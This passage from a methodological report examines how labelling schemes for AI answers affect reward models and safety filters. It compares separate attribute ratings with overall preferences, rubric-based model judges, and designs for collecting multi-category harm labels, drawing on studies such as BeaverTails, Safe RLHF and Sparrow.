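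Fact-checking narrows the gap. If it takes five minutes and only the correctness question requires it, the totals become 525 and 1,325 seconds. A compromise is to have one person read the pair and answer the other four questions, while a second person reads it only to check the facts. This takes 725 seconds, and the second person can be a specialist.

The checker would still see the confident tone of a wrong answer. A team could reduce the tone's influence by giving the checker a plain list of the claims in each answer, such as "rice keeps in the fridge for two weeks", though somebody would have to extract the claims first.

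None of these studies shows whether separate passes produce better judgements of AI answers, because none randomly assigned people to answer the same questions together or one at a time. Ito and Kashima's comparison of the two schemes comes closest, but it used restaurant reviews and personal profiles and did not assign people randomly. A direct test could adapt Hosking's experiment by wording the same factual errors assertively in some answers and hesitantly in others. If people asked only about correctness miss just as many of the assertive errors as people given the full form, the extra readings are not worth paying for.

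## Do separate ratings train a better reward model than one overall preference?

A preference comparison and a set of attribute ratings teach a reward model in different ways.

### What a comparison teaches

According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), most reward models at that time learned from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

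P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the program gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.05 if the preferred answer scored 3 higher than the other and 3.05 if it scored 3 lower, so the program learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

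A single score means little by itself, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the gaps between scores unchanged. On the test answers Wang and colleagues used, their best reward model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

A reward model can instead predict a separate score for each quality and add them up:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *r*ₖ is the score for quality *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. Suppose answer A to the rice question covers the fridge, the freezer and reheating, but overstates how long rice keeps. Answer B gives the right number of days and little else. A labeller scores A at 5 for helpfulness and 2 for accuracy, and B at 3 for helpfulness and 5 for accuracy. If we treat the weighted totals as Bradley-Terry scores, the weights determine which answer is more likely to be preferred.

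| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on accuracy | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 27% |

If we know only that somebody preferred A, we can't tell why. She may care mostly about helpfulness. She may care more about accuracy and have made one of the 27% of choices that go the other way. Or she may not have noticed the wrong number, in which case A wins with any of these weights.

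Thousands of overall preferences can show how much each quality matters, but only if the qualities vary separately. If some pairs differ only in accuracy, the choices on those pairs show how much accuracy matters. But if the more accurate answers are usually also longer, the reward model can fit the same choices by scoring longer answers higher.

### Who sets the weights?

A labeller who gives one overall preference weighs the qualities against each other, but with separate ratings the developer has to choose the weights. Wang and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, for each of their five qualities, and kept the combination that scored best on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. In effect, the people who decided which of those answers were better chose the weights. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to compare their finished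 reward models.

Developers may choose weights without meaning to. UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, has an overall score and four separate ones. *Interpretable Preferences* reports that developers turn these into pairs using either the overall score or the average of the other four. Averaging gives every quality the same weight, and in the rice example it would make B the winner, by 4 to 3.5.

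The weights can also be learned from data. *Interpretable Preferences* first trains a model on all the separate ratings. A small layer then learns from preference comparisons how to combine the scores, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The weights then depend again on the judgements of whoever made the comparisons, but the separate scores can still be inspected.

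### Marking faults in long answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both kinds of feedback from the same group of workers. A small language model, T5-large, answered factual questions with the help of Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers who had passed a trial task looked for three types of fault:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which they highlighted
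- wrong or unverifiable facts, which they highlighted in the remaining text
- missing information, for which they marked the passage sentences that the answer should have used

They then rewrote the answer to correct the faults. For the preference data, workers saw four answers to a question and compared all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. They had to consider every error they could find but did not mark any.

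Both tasks took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. Fault marking produced one marked and corrected answer per question, while the other task produced judgements on four answers.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They agreed on whether a clause had the first type of fault 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual fault 92% of the time, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time. These percentages include agreement by chance. About 75% of answers were incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60. Wu and colleagues say that workers agreed less on preferences. Comparing raw percentages would exaggerate that difference, because two people are less likely to agree by chance when choosing between A, B and a tie than when choosing between yes and no.

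The researchers trained three reward models, one for each type of fault. The first gave each clause +1 if it found no fault and −1 if it found one, and the second did the same for each sentence. The third gave the whole answer a single score for completeness, and was trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons that the researchers generated from the workers' corrections. They weighted the three rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. They compared this combination with a single reward model that was trained on the overall preferences and scored only the finished answer.

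Each reward then trained its own copy of T5-large, and people compared the results on 200 questions.

| | Fault-based training better | Tie | Preference-based training better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

Fault-based training also led to fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. But the workers checked for these with the same definitions they had used to produce the training data, which favours the model that learned from those definitions. Overall quality is a fairer test, and there the fault-based model led by 61 questions to 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

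The preference-based reward model was also weak, picking the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The completeness model got 70.9% of its pairs right with fewer than half as many training pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. That is plausible, but the completeness pairs came from a fixed formula applied to the corrected answers, and a model can learn a consistent formula more easily than the choices of 15 people.

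### Denser feedback or separate categories?

The fault-based reward differed from the overall reward in two ways. It separated the types of fault, and it gave feedback during the answer instead of only at the end. A penalty straight after a false sentence identifies the sentence the model should avoid, while one low score for the whole answer does not.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues tested the effect of timing alone. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce less toxic text, with an existing toxicity detector as the reward. Toxicity was the only fault scored, so there were no categories to separate. In one version the detector scored the finished text, and in the other it measured how much each new sentence changed the toxicity. The average toxicity score (for the worst of four attempts) was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with a score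 after each sentence. The more frequent feedback also made the text more fluent.

Some or all of the gain on long answers could have the same cause. To separate the two possible causes, the researchers would have needed one reward that marks each sentence as faulty or not without naming the type of fault, and another that scores the three types of fault only at the end of the answer.

The completeness reward came only at the end of the answer, and removing it lowered the completeness score from 0.266 to 0.123. A separate category can therefore steer a model without dense feedback, but it is still unknown whether it does so better than an overall preference.

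Separate rewards also let the researchers change the model's behaviour without collecting new labels. They varied the weight on the first type of fault and kept the other two fixed. The shares below are the reward models' estimates.

| Weight on the first type | Clauses without that fault | Sentences without factual faults | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 24% shorter |
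| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | standard |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 11% longer |

Penalising irrelevance more heavily made the answers shorter but less factual, because the model copied less from the passages. A developer who adjusts such a weight may not expect this kind of trade-off from its name.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang and colleagues had attribute ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers, which allowed a closer comparison. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than T5, on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

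| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

They multiplied the penalty for a wrong prediction by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. They conclude that ratings and preferences work about equally well if the training uses all the information in the labels, and that combining them works best. Real preferences improved on the helpfulness ratings, but pairs made from the ratings did not, so the comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings missed.

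The gaps are small. A score of 93% on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose the best of several saved versions of each model to report. The 1.2-point gain from strength is more convincing than the 0.6-point gap between five qualities and one.

Comparing ratings with preferences is also different from comparing separate ratings with one overall judgement. A helpfulness rating is itself close to an overall judgement, and the answer rated more helpful was nearly always the preferred one. The better comparison is between the first two rows of the table, where adding four more qualities did not help. The search for weights could have set those four to zero, so learning them apparently did not improve the five-quality model's helpfulness score. But RewardBench records only which answer is better overall, so it gives a reward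 model no credit for identifying an answer as correct but too long.

### One score for a picture, or twelve?

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected separate scores to help most when examples were scarce, but found the opposite. They used about 5,000 computer-generated pictures that people had rated from 1 to 4 for satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others predicted up to 12 qualities, such as brightness, distortion and whether the picture showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined those predictions in a weighted sum.

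The direct model predicted people's satisfaction better, both for the same number of pictures and for the same estimated cost. But when each kind of reward model was used to pick from newly generated pictures, people preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the 12-quality model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

Collins and colleagues then made up their own rule for rating a picture good or bad, based on a short series of checks on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three qualities beat the direct model. Adding more qualities helped little, and a model with only the wrong qualities did much worse. A two-stage model like this discards anything its list doesn't cover, so someone has to know in advance what people care about.

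The separate scores came from AI models, so the experiment is limited evidence about human labelling. Human ratings of the same qualities might have been more useful, or noisier. The estimate of the time needed for separate scores was also too high, because it assumed that each takes as long as an overall one. When people compared pictures, an overall judgement took 52.7 seconds and judgements on eight image qualities took 186 seconds in total, which is about three and a half times as long, rather than the eight times that assumption implies.

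A reward model can use separate ratings without having to derive overall preference from them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a single network with one output for overall preference and others for separate qualities, so it can learn from both kinds of label.

### Rewards from written criteria

These experiments used models that are now old, and much of the research in 2025 and 2026 concerns a different kind of reward. For each request, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria, often called a rubric, and a language model judges the answer against it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets, which is the earlier formula with each rating replaced by whether the criterion is met.

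A list for the rice question might give 5 points for the right storage time, 2 for advice on freezing and 1 for advice on reheating. Answer A would get 3 of the 8 points and answer B would get 5. Another request would have its own list, which removes one weakness of a fixed set of qualities. A person or, increasingly, a language model still has to choose the criteria and the points. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria while playing several roles. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model writes one list per request, and a judge that can run code gives a verdict on each criterion. The judge uses the same list for every answer to a request, and an answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers the judge has seen.

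Some of this work still uses overall judgements. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion separately, and uses another prompt to get a global score. The judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) read the whole list of criteria and give a single rating, so they weigh the criteria themselves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of answers during training and uses the comparisons to add new criteria to the list.

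### Should a model judge see the whole list?

A model judge can check each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one, which resembles the choice between per-item and holistic schemes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with two judges in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, and measured the effects on two small models they trained on medical and scientific questions.

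Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list, while the larger judge changed much less. Models trained with separate judgements scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce at least 10 wins 23% of the time. Their average advantage was 0.012 with the smaller judge and 0.004 with the larger, on a scale where most scores lay between 0.14 and 0.59. The layout therefore made little difference to the final model when the judge was capable. The "correct" verdicts in this study came from a vote among three stronger models, so its accuracy figures don't measure agreement with people.

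*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often an LLM judge changes its verdict on a criterion when other criteria appear beside it. On medical conversations, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together. All the verdicts matched in 36% of conversations. This figure is lower largely because a single changed verdict is enough to rule out a match. If each conversation had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, about 30% of conversations (0.887¹⁰) would have no changes. The judge was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the same task, so the changes were not random variation. The study treats the separate verdicts as the standard, without showing that they are closer to what people would say.

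*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 5,003 judgements from nine collections. Its main question was whether cheap classifiers could replace language models as judges, and the answer was the same whether the language models saw one criterion or the whole list. The judges agreed with one another far more than with people. On answers from HelpSteer2, the collection that Wang's team labelled, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. A baseline that gave constant scores without reading the answers matched the human rating 60% of the time, more often than any of the three language models in the main test.

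High agreement between model judges is poor evidence that they judge as people do. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the written criteria made five model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

Results for model judges don't carry over to human labellers either. Rao and Callison-Burch made judging one criterion at a time their standard method, a sensible precaution based partly on research on halo effects in people, including Thorndike's. But a model starts each request with no memory of its previous verdict, while a person who returns to an answer remembers what she thought of it. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that separate requests multiply the cost of a model judge by far less than the number of criteria, whereas a person has to read or recall the answer each time.

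### How labelling errors reach the reward

Random mistakes in preference labels mostly shrink the reward gaps that the reward model learns. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2, so that careful labellers prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 10% of all choices are accidentally reversed, the better answer wins only 80% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.4 but still ranks the answers correctly.

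Missed faults can do more damage. Suppose 80% of sentences of a certain kind are false, and labellers find 60% of factual errors. They will mark only 48% of these sentences as false. A reward model like Wu's, which predicts the more likely label, will learn to classify these sentences as correct and give them +1. If labellers mainly miss errors that are stated confidently, as Hosking and colleagues found, the new model also learns that confidence is rewarded.

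Combining separate ratings in a weighted sum does not remove a halo effect. If fluent writing raises every rating by half a point and the weights add up to 1, the total also rises by half a point, whatever the individual weights are. An overall preference can contain the same bias.

Researchers have measured some steps of this process. Kern and colleagues showed that layout changes both human labels and the predictions of a small classifier, but they studied tweets, not AI answers. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of noisy preferences on a reward model, which they trained on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences. The model scored 93.7 when they left out pairs on which labellers disagreed widely and used only the three most similar verdicts on each remaining pair. Adding those pairs back lowered the score to 92.7, and also using every labeller's verdict lowered it to 92.3. This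 test does not show which labelling scheme produces less noise.

Training a model on the reward can magnify a gap in the labels. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the model copied long stretches from the passages and its answers became 76% longer. But more accurate judgements don't always produce a better model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the larger judge was less accurate when it scored each criterion from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false, yet the models trained with 0-to-10 scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The training method relies on differences in score between several answers to the same request, and finer scores produce fewer ties.

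None of these experiments varied only the scheme that human labellers used and then measured the effect on a finished assistant. To test this, researchers would randomly assign people to give either separate ratings or overall preferences for the same pay, train a reward model on each set of labels, and have other people compare the resulting assistants. The study would also have to be large. In Wu's comparison of overall quality, fault-based training won about 55% of the questions on which people had a preference. A study would need about 780 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size, and Wu's had 110.

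## How should safety labels with many harm categories be collected?

Safety labels record whether an AI answer is harmful and in what way. Developers use them to train reward models and build filters that block harmful answers. The lists of harms are long, the definitions overlap, and most harms are rare in ordinary use. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and some of the material is distressing to read.

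The harm label for the short answer about rice depends on which categories are on the list. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of AI answers that labellers at a Chinese annotation firm sorted into 14 harm categories. "Two weeks in the fridge" would fit its category for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later project from the same university, uses 19 categories but has none for misinformation. A labeller could choose "endangering public health", whose examples of minor harm include cooking with stale ingredients, or "physical harm", which covers unintentional injury, or both.

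Labellers often tick certain categories together. The correlation between discrimination and hate speech is 0.41 in BeaverTails, and the correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55 in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF attributes the latter to real overlap, but some of the correlation may come from labellers who tick extra boxes once an answer looks bad. In one published example, advice on bribing an official is labelled as a privacy violation as well as both kinds of crime, though it doesn't reveal anyone's personal information.

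### Why a few false alarms matter so much

Suppose 1% of answers fall in a harm category and labellers find 90% of them. The precision of their labels then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which is how often they flag answers outside the category.

| | False-positive rate of 2% | False-positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers found | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 10 |
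| Other answers wrongly flagged | 198 | about 50 |
| Precision | 31% | 65% |

Plain accuracy hides most of this difference, at 97.9% in one case and 99.4% in the other.

The false-positive rates of two labelling schemes could realistically differ by 1.5 percentage points. In the vaccine study, annotators ticked about three more boxes per hundred under the five-reading schemes than with the full list, though some of the extra ticks were correct.

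False alarms also add up when there are many categories. Ji and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. If labellers wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers in each category, and these errors are independent, about 25% of harmless answers will get at least one flag. At 0.5% per category, about 7% will.

The BeaverTails labels can't show how serious this problem would be in ordinary use, because the dataset started from questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe". At that rate, labellers who find 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of the rest have a precision of 98%. The same labellers could produce mostly false alarms on everyday conversations, where harmful answers are rarer.

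Ordinary quality checks are also weak for rare harms. For BeaverTails, researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. A labeller could meet that standard for a rare category without ever ticking it.

A better use of the money is to have a second person read every flagged answer. In the case with 31% precision, this takes only 288 more readings. If the two people's mistakes are independent, both flag 81 harmful answers and about 4 harmless ones, which raises precision to 95% and lowers recall to 81%. If the second person repeats half of the false alarms, precision rises only to 45%, so clear definitions still matter.

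This check doesn't recover any of the ten missed answers. They are spread among 9,712 unflagged ones, so an inspector would have to read nearly a thousand answers, on average, to find each one. Planting known harmful answers in the labellers' batches is a less laborious way to estimate recall, provided the planted answers are as hard to spot as real ones.

### One labeller, the whole list

For BeaverTails, a team of 70 people labelled about 100,000 different question-and-answer pairs, with more than three labellers per pair on average. They first judged each pair against the 14 harm categories, which determined whether it was labelled safe. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and could see the safety labels as they did so.

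Ji and colleagues call their safety judgement "holistic" in a third sense, meaning that the labeller judges the question and answer as a whole. A request for help with a crime followed by a refusal is therefore labelled safe, even though the request would be unsafe on its own.

Labellers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. Since 55% of the labels were "unsafe", two people would agree about half the time by chance, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. They agreed less often on the rankings, 62.39% of the time for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. If these figures refer to choices between two answers without ties, the chance-corrected values are only about 0.25 and 0.22.

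For the first two weeks of the project, labellers judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, using simpler criteria for harm. The researchers rejected every batch. They then separated the two tasks and broke the safety question into 14 categories. In quality checks, their agreement with the labellers rose by about 15%, and they credit the new form for much of the improvement, though they did not compare the two schemes in an experiment.

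That explanation is plausible, because a labeller who isn't sure what "harmful" means can more easily decide whether an answer encourages theft. But over the same two months, the labellers gained experience and their managers brought questions to the researchers almost daily. The new form also changed two things at once. The project therefore gives some support for asking labellers about specific categories rather than for a vague overall verdict, but it doesn't show whether they should see the categories together or separately.

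### Suggestions from a model and deliberate omissions

For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them before the 28 labellers decided. The labellers also rated the severity of each harmful answer as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers agreed with the labellers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 86.2% of the time. These are raw percentages, and the researchers did not report a comparison with labellers who worked without suggestions.

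A suggestion could remind a labeller of a category she would have overlooked, or persuade her to accept a wrong one. The quality checks might not reveal which happened, because GPT-4 also carried out the first inspection and is likely to approve a wrong label that it suggested. People then inspected a sample of the labels that passed, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The instructions also allowed labellers to leave out some categories that applied. If an answer could cause serious physical harm and minor economic harm, a labeller could tick only the physical harm. This keeps the labels focused on the most serious harms, but an empty box no longer means that a harm is absent. A filter for economic crime trained on these labels would treat some true cases as counterexamples. Recording a severity for each category would avoid this, but labellers would have more questions to complete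 about harmful answers.

### Should helpfulness and harm share one verdict?

A labeller who compares detailed instructions for a crime with a refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm, because the instructions may be what the user asked for. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers compare answers on helpfulness and harm separately. They used the two-stage form from BeaverTails and employed 70 people, chosen by a test from about 200 candidates. For comparison, they collected a single combined preference on answers from their first round of training.

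| Judgement | Agreement in Safe RLHF | Agreement in BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 62.39% |
| Harmlessness | 66.53% | 60.91% |
| Both combined | 61.65% | not reported |

In Safe RLHF, labellers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately than when they gave one combined judgement. The researchers approved fewer than 80% of the combined judgements they inspected, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that separate questions spare labellers the conflict between the two aims.

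BeaverTails weakens this evidence. Its annotators judged the qualities separately, using much the same form, and agreed about as often as Safe RLHF's annotators did on the combined verdict. The difference in agreement between separate and combined questions in Safe RLHF is therefore about as large as the difference between two projects that both used separate questions. Safe RLHF also doesn't report randomly assigning people to the two forms, so differences in the annotators' practice or in the answers they judged could account for part of the gap between the forms.

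Agreement on harmlessness is also easier because the BeaverTails instructions require labellers always to rank a safe answer above an unsafe one, and labellers can see which answers are safe. This rule decides many harmlessness comparisons in advance, but it can't decide a combined judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness, because a safe but useless answer might then rank lower.

Separate judgements are still useful because they leave the trade-off to the developer. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call a cost. They then trained an assistant to maximise

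average helpfulness − λ × average cost

The weight λ rises when the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. A team could not apply such a limit to a combined preference, which has no separate harm score. But the method controls only the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on the same separately collected preferences, points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

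In PKU-SafeRLHF, labellers gave both separate and combined preferences for the same answers. The researchers trained three models on each kind of preference and compared them with the untrained versions. Models trained on separate preferences had higher win rates in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. However, the training method also differed, so the gain could come from the method's adjustable weight as much as from the form of the labels.

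In one test, BeaverTails kept the adjustable weight and changed only the source of the harm score. When the score was learned from people's harmlessness rankings and safety labels, GPT-4 judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the original model in 82.57% of comparisons. When the score came from 14 category classifiers, the figure was 64.50% using the highest of their probabilities and 59.07% using the average.

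Averaging does badly because it dilutes a high probability in a single category. An answer with a 95% probability of encouraging violence and a 1% probability of every other harm averages 8%, while one with a 50% probability in three categories averages 12% and so looks worse. Ji and colleagues also note that an answer with several harm labels isn't necessarily more dangerous than an answer with one. Category labels are useful for finding and sorting harmful answers, but the rankings gave the assistant more information about which answer was worse.

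### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used a per-item scheme for Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In each conversation, a labeller saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. Each rule had to be short and make sense alone because labellers saw a different one in each conversation.

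This design deals with low base rates by having labellers create the examples. After training, Sparrow still broke the chosen rule in 8% of these conversations. At that base rate, labellers who find 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of the other conversations have a precision of 80%, compared with 31% at a base rate of 1%. However, these conversations are unlike ordinary use, so the 8% is a poor guide to how often a typical user would see a violation.

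Each conversation also gets a label for only one rule. If the chatbot makes a threat while the labeller is asking about investments, the label for financial advice won't record it. Glaese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a conversation breaks one given rule, so they didn't have to treat rules the labeller wasn't asked about as unbroken. A team that needed all 23 labels for existing conversations would have to show each conversation to labellers 23 times, once per rule.

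Someone who has spent several minutes trying to make a chatbot break a rule may be biased towards counting a doubtful reply as a success. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that people did not always agree about violations and often lacked the knowledge to check claims. They report that asking about specific rules helped them find and correct particular failures, which a single general rule would make harder.

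### When people disagree about what is unsafe

A team can also collect many opinions on each example. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings that a large, demographically varied group gave to conversations between people and chatbots. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the five DICES areas as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

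One part of the collection has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India. According to *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, this part contains 27,748 questions with an average of 72 responses each. That is about 28 questions per conversation. One overall question asks whether the chatbot's last reply is unsafe for any reason, and raters can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

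Asking 72 people to label a reply can reveal disagreement that is easy to miss with three. Suppose 30% of people consider a reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen people would call it safe 78% of the time, and all three would agree 37% of the time. With 72 people, the estimated share who consider it unsafe would usually fall within about 11 percentage points of the true 30%. A developer could then check whether those people have something in common, such as where they live.

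Collecting 72 readings per answer is too expensive for finding rare harms, since 10,000 answers would need 720,000 readings. That much labelling makes more sense for a smaller set of disputed examples, or for deciding what a policy should say before labellers apply it.

### Combining narrow questions into one scale

Labellers can also disagree because some are stricter than others. Kennedy and colleagues address this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). They combine answers to several narrow questions about hate speech into one score and correct it for each labeller's severity. In a simple model of this kind, the chance of a "yes" is

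P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* − *d* − *s*))

Here *h* is how hateful the comment is, *d* is how extreme a comment must be before people answer "yes" to a given question, and *s* is how reluctant the labeller is to say "yes". In an invented example, a comment has *h* = 1, and labellers are asked whether it is insulting (*d* = −1) and whether it calls for violence (*d* = 2).

| Labeller | Chance of "yes" to insulting | Chance of "yes" to violence |
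|---|---|---|
| Average (*s* = 0) | 88% | 27% |
| Reluctant (*s* = 1) | 73% | 12% |

A program estimates all three quantities from many answers. It treats a "not insulting" answer from the reluctant labeller as weaker evidence that the comment is mild than the same answer from the average labeller.

The correction works only if labellers' assignments overlap. If only one specialist answers the question about violence, the program can estimate only the sum *d* + *s* for that question, so it can't separate the rarity of calls for violence from the specialist's reluctance to report them. A team that gives each category to one person would therefore need other people to label some of the same examples for that category.

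A halo effect also violates the model's assumption that a labeller's answers to different questions are independent given *h*, *d* and *s*. A single severity number can't describe a labeller who is strict about religious insults but relaxed about political ones. If that difference reflects the labeller's experience, correcting for it would remove the kind of disagreement that DICES records.

A single scale suits questions about degrees of the same thing. It makes less sense for a list that includes both copyright infringement and animal abuse, since one isn't a milder form of the other. For such a list, a team could use a separate scale for each broad kind of harm.

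### Three designs compared

Suppose a team has to label 10,000 existing answers for 14 harms, and 500 of them are harmful in some way. Reading a question and its answer takes 20 seconds, which is about right for the BeaverTails average of 75 words, and each yes-or-no decision takes one second. In the design with a screen, one person decides whether each answer is harmful at all, and a second person labels the flagged answers for all 14 categories. The screen catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

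| Design | Hours of work | Readings of harmful answers | Harmful answers read per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 categories at once | 94 | 500 | 5 |
| Yes/no screen, then 14 categories | 58 + 6 | 500 + 450 | 9, then 74 |
| One specialist per category | 817 | 7,000 | 9 |

At $9 an hour, near the top of the range BeaverTails labellers earned, wages would be about $850 for the full list, $580 with a screen and $7,350 for the specialists, though real specialists would cost more. The screen saves only about a third of the time because most of the work is reading, and someone still has to read everything.

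Annotators probably miss more per reading with the full list than with a single question, as in the video experiment. But the team could have two people go through the whole list and still use less than a quarter of the hours that the specialists need.

The screen misses 50 harmful answers, which nobody reviews again, but it greatly improves precision for rare harms. Suppose a category has 100 true cases, and the screen passes 90 of them along with 550 other answers. If the second labeller finds 90% of the true cases that pass and wrongly ticks 2% of the other answers, precision is 88% and recall is 81%. Even if harder cases raised the false-positive rate to 10%, precision would be 60%.

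As with the vaccine passages, a more lenient screen would add little time. If it catches 97% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of the others, the job takes 72 hours instead of 64 and misses only 15 harmful answers. The screening question also has to be clear, since the early trouble with BeaverTails came partly from labellers and researchers disagreeing about what "harmless" meant. The form should therefore list the 14 harms above its single question. The overall question in DICES similarly names examples such as unsafe advice, stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

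Separate specialists make sense for harms that need expert knowledge, such as dangerous medical advice. They may also notice more within their own subject, but each would find a true case in only about one answer in a hundred. Such rarity encourages careless misses and false alarms. If a specialist reads only the 640 answers that passed the stricter screen, the work takes less than four hours instead of 58.

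A program could do the first screening and greatly reduce how much people have to read, but only if it covers the same harms as the labels. In tests for BeaverTails, OpenAI's moderation tool failed to flag harmful answers about terrorism, privacy violations and drugs, which BeaverTails attributes to the tool's narrower list of categories. In the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the tool found only 5% of unsafe answers, though 96% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. These results are from 2023 and 2024, and newer tools may do much better. A team should still have people read a random sample of the answers the program passes, because a program can be right about nearly everything it flags and still miss whole categories of harm.

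### Protecting labellers from harmful material

The rate at which labellers read harmful answers matters as well as the total. In the design with a screen, the second labeller reads 74 harmful answers an hour, about 14 times as many as someone with the full list. Spreading those six hours over several people and several days would reduce the intensity for each person. Mixing in harmless answers would also give them some relief and help prevent the contrast effect that appeared in the tweet experiments.

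Assigning one specialist to each category increases total exposure the most, because 14 people read every harmful answer. The specialist looking for copyright infringement must also read descriptions of child abuse. Sending each flagged answer only to the relevant specialist would prevent this, but the child-abuse specialist would then read little besides descriptions of child abuse.

Glaese and colleagues limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics, surveyed labellers about their well-being, and let them skip any task or rule without penalty. Skipping is easier when labellers are assigned one rule at a time, since a person who wants to avoid content about self-harm can decline that rule before the conversation starts. A labeller who checks existing answers against a full list of rules may not know what an answer contains until she has read it. A coarse content warning from a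 program or an earlier reader could let her skip the answer before reading it.

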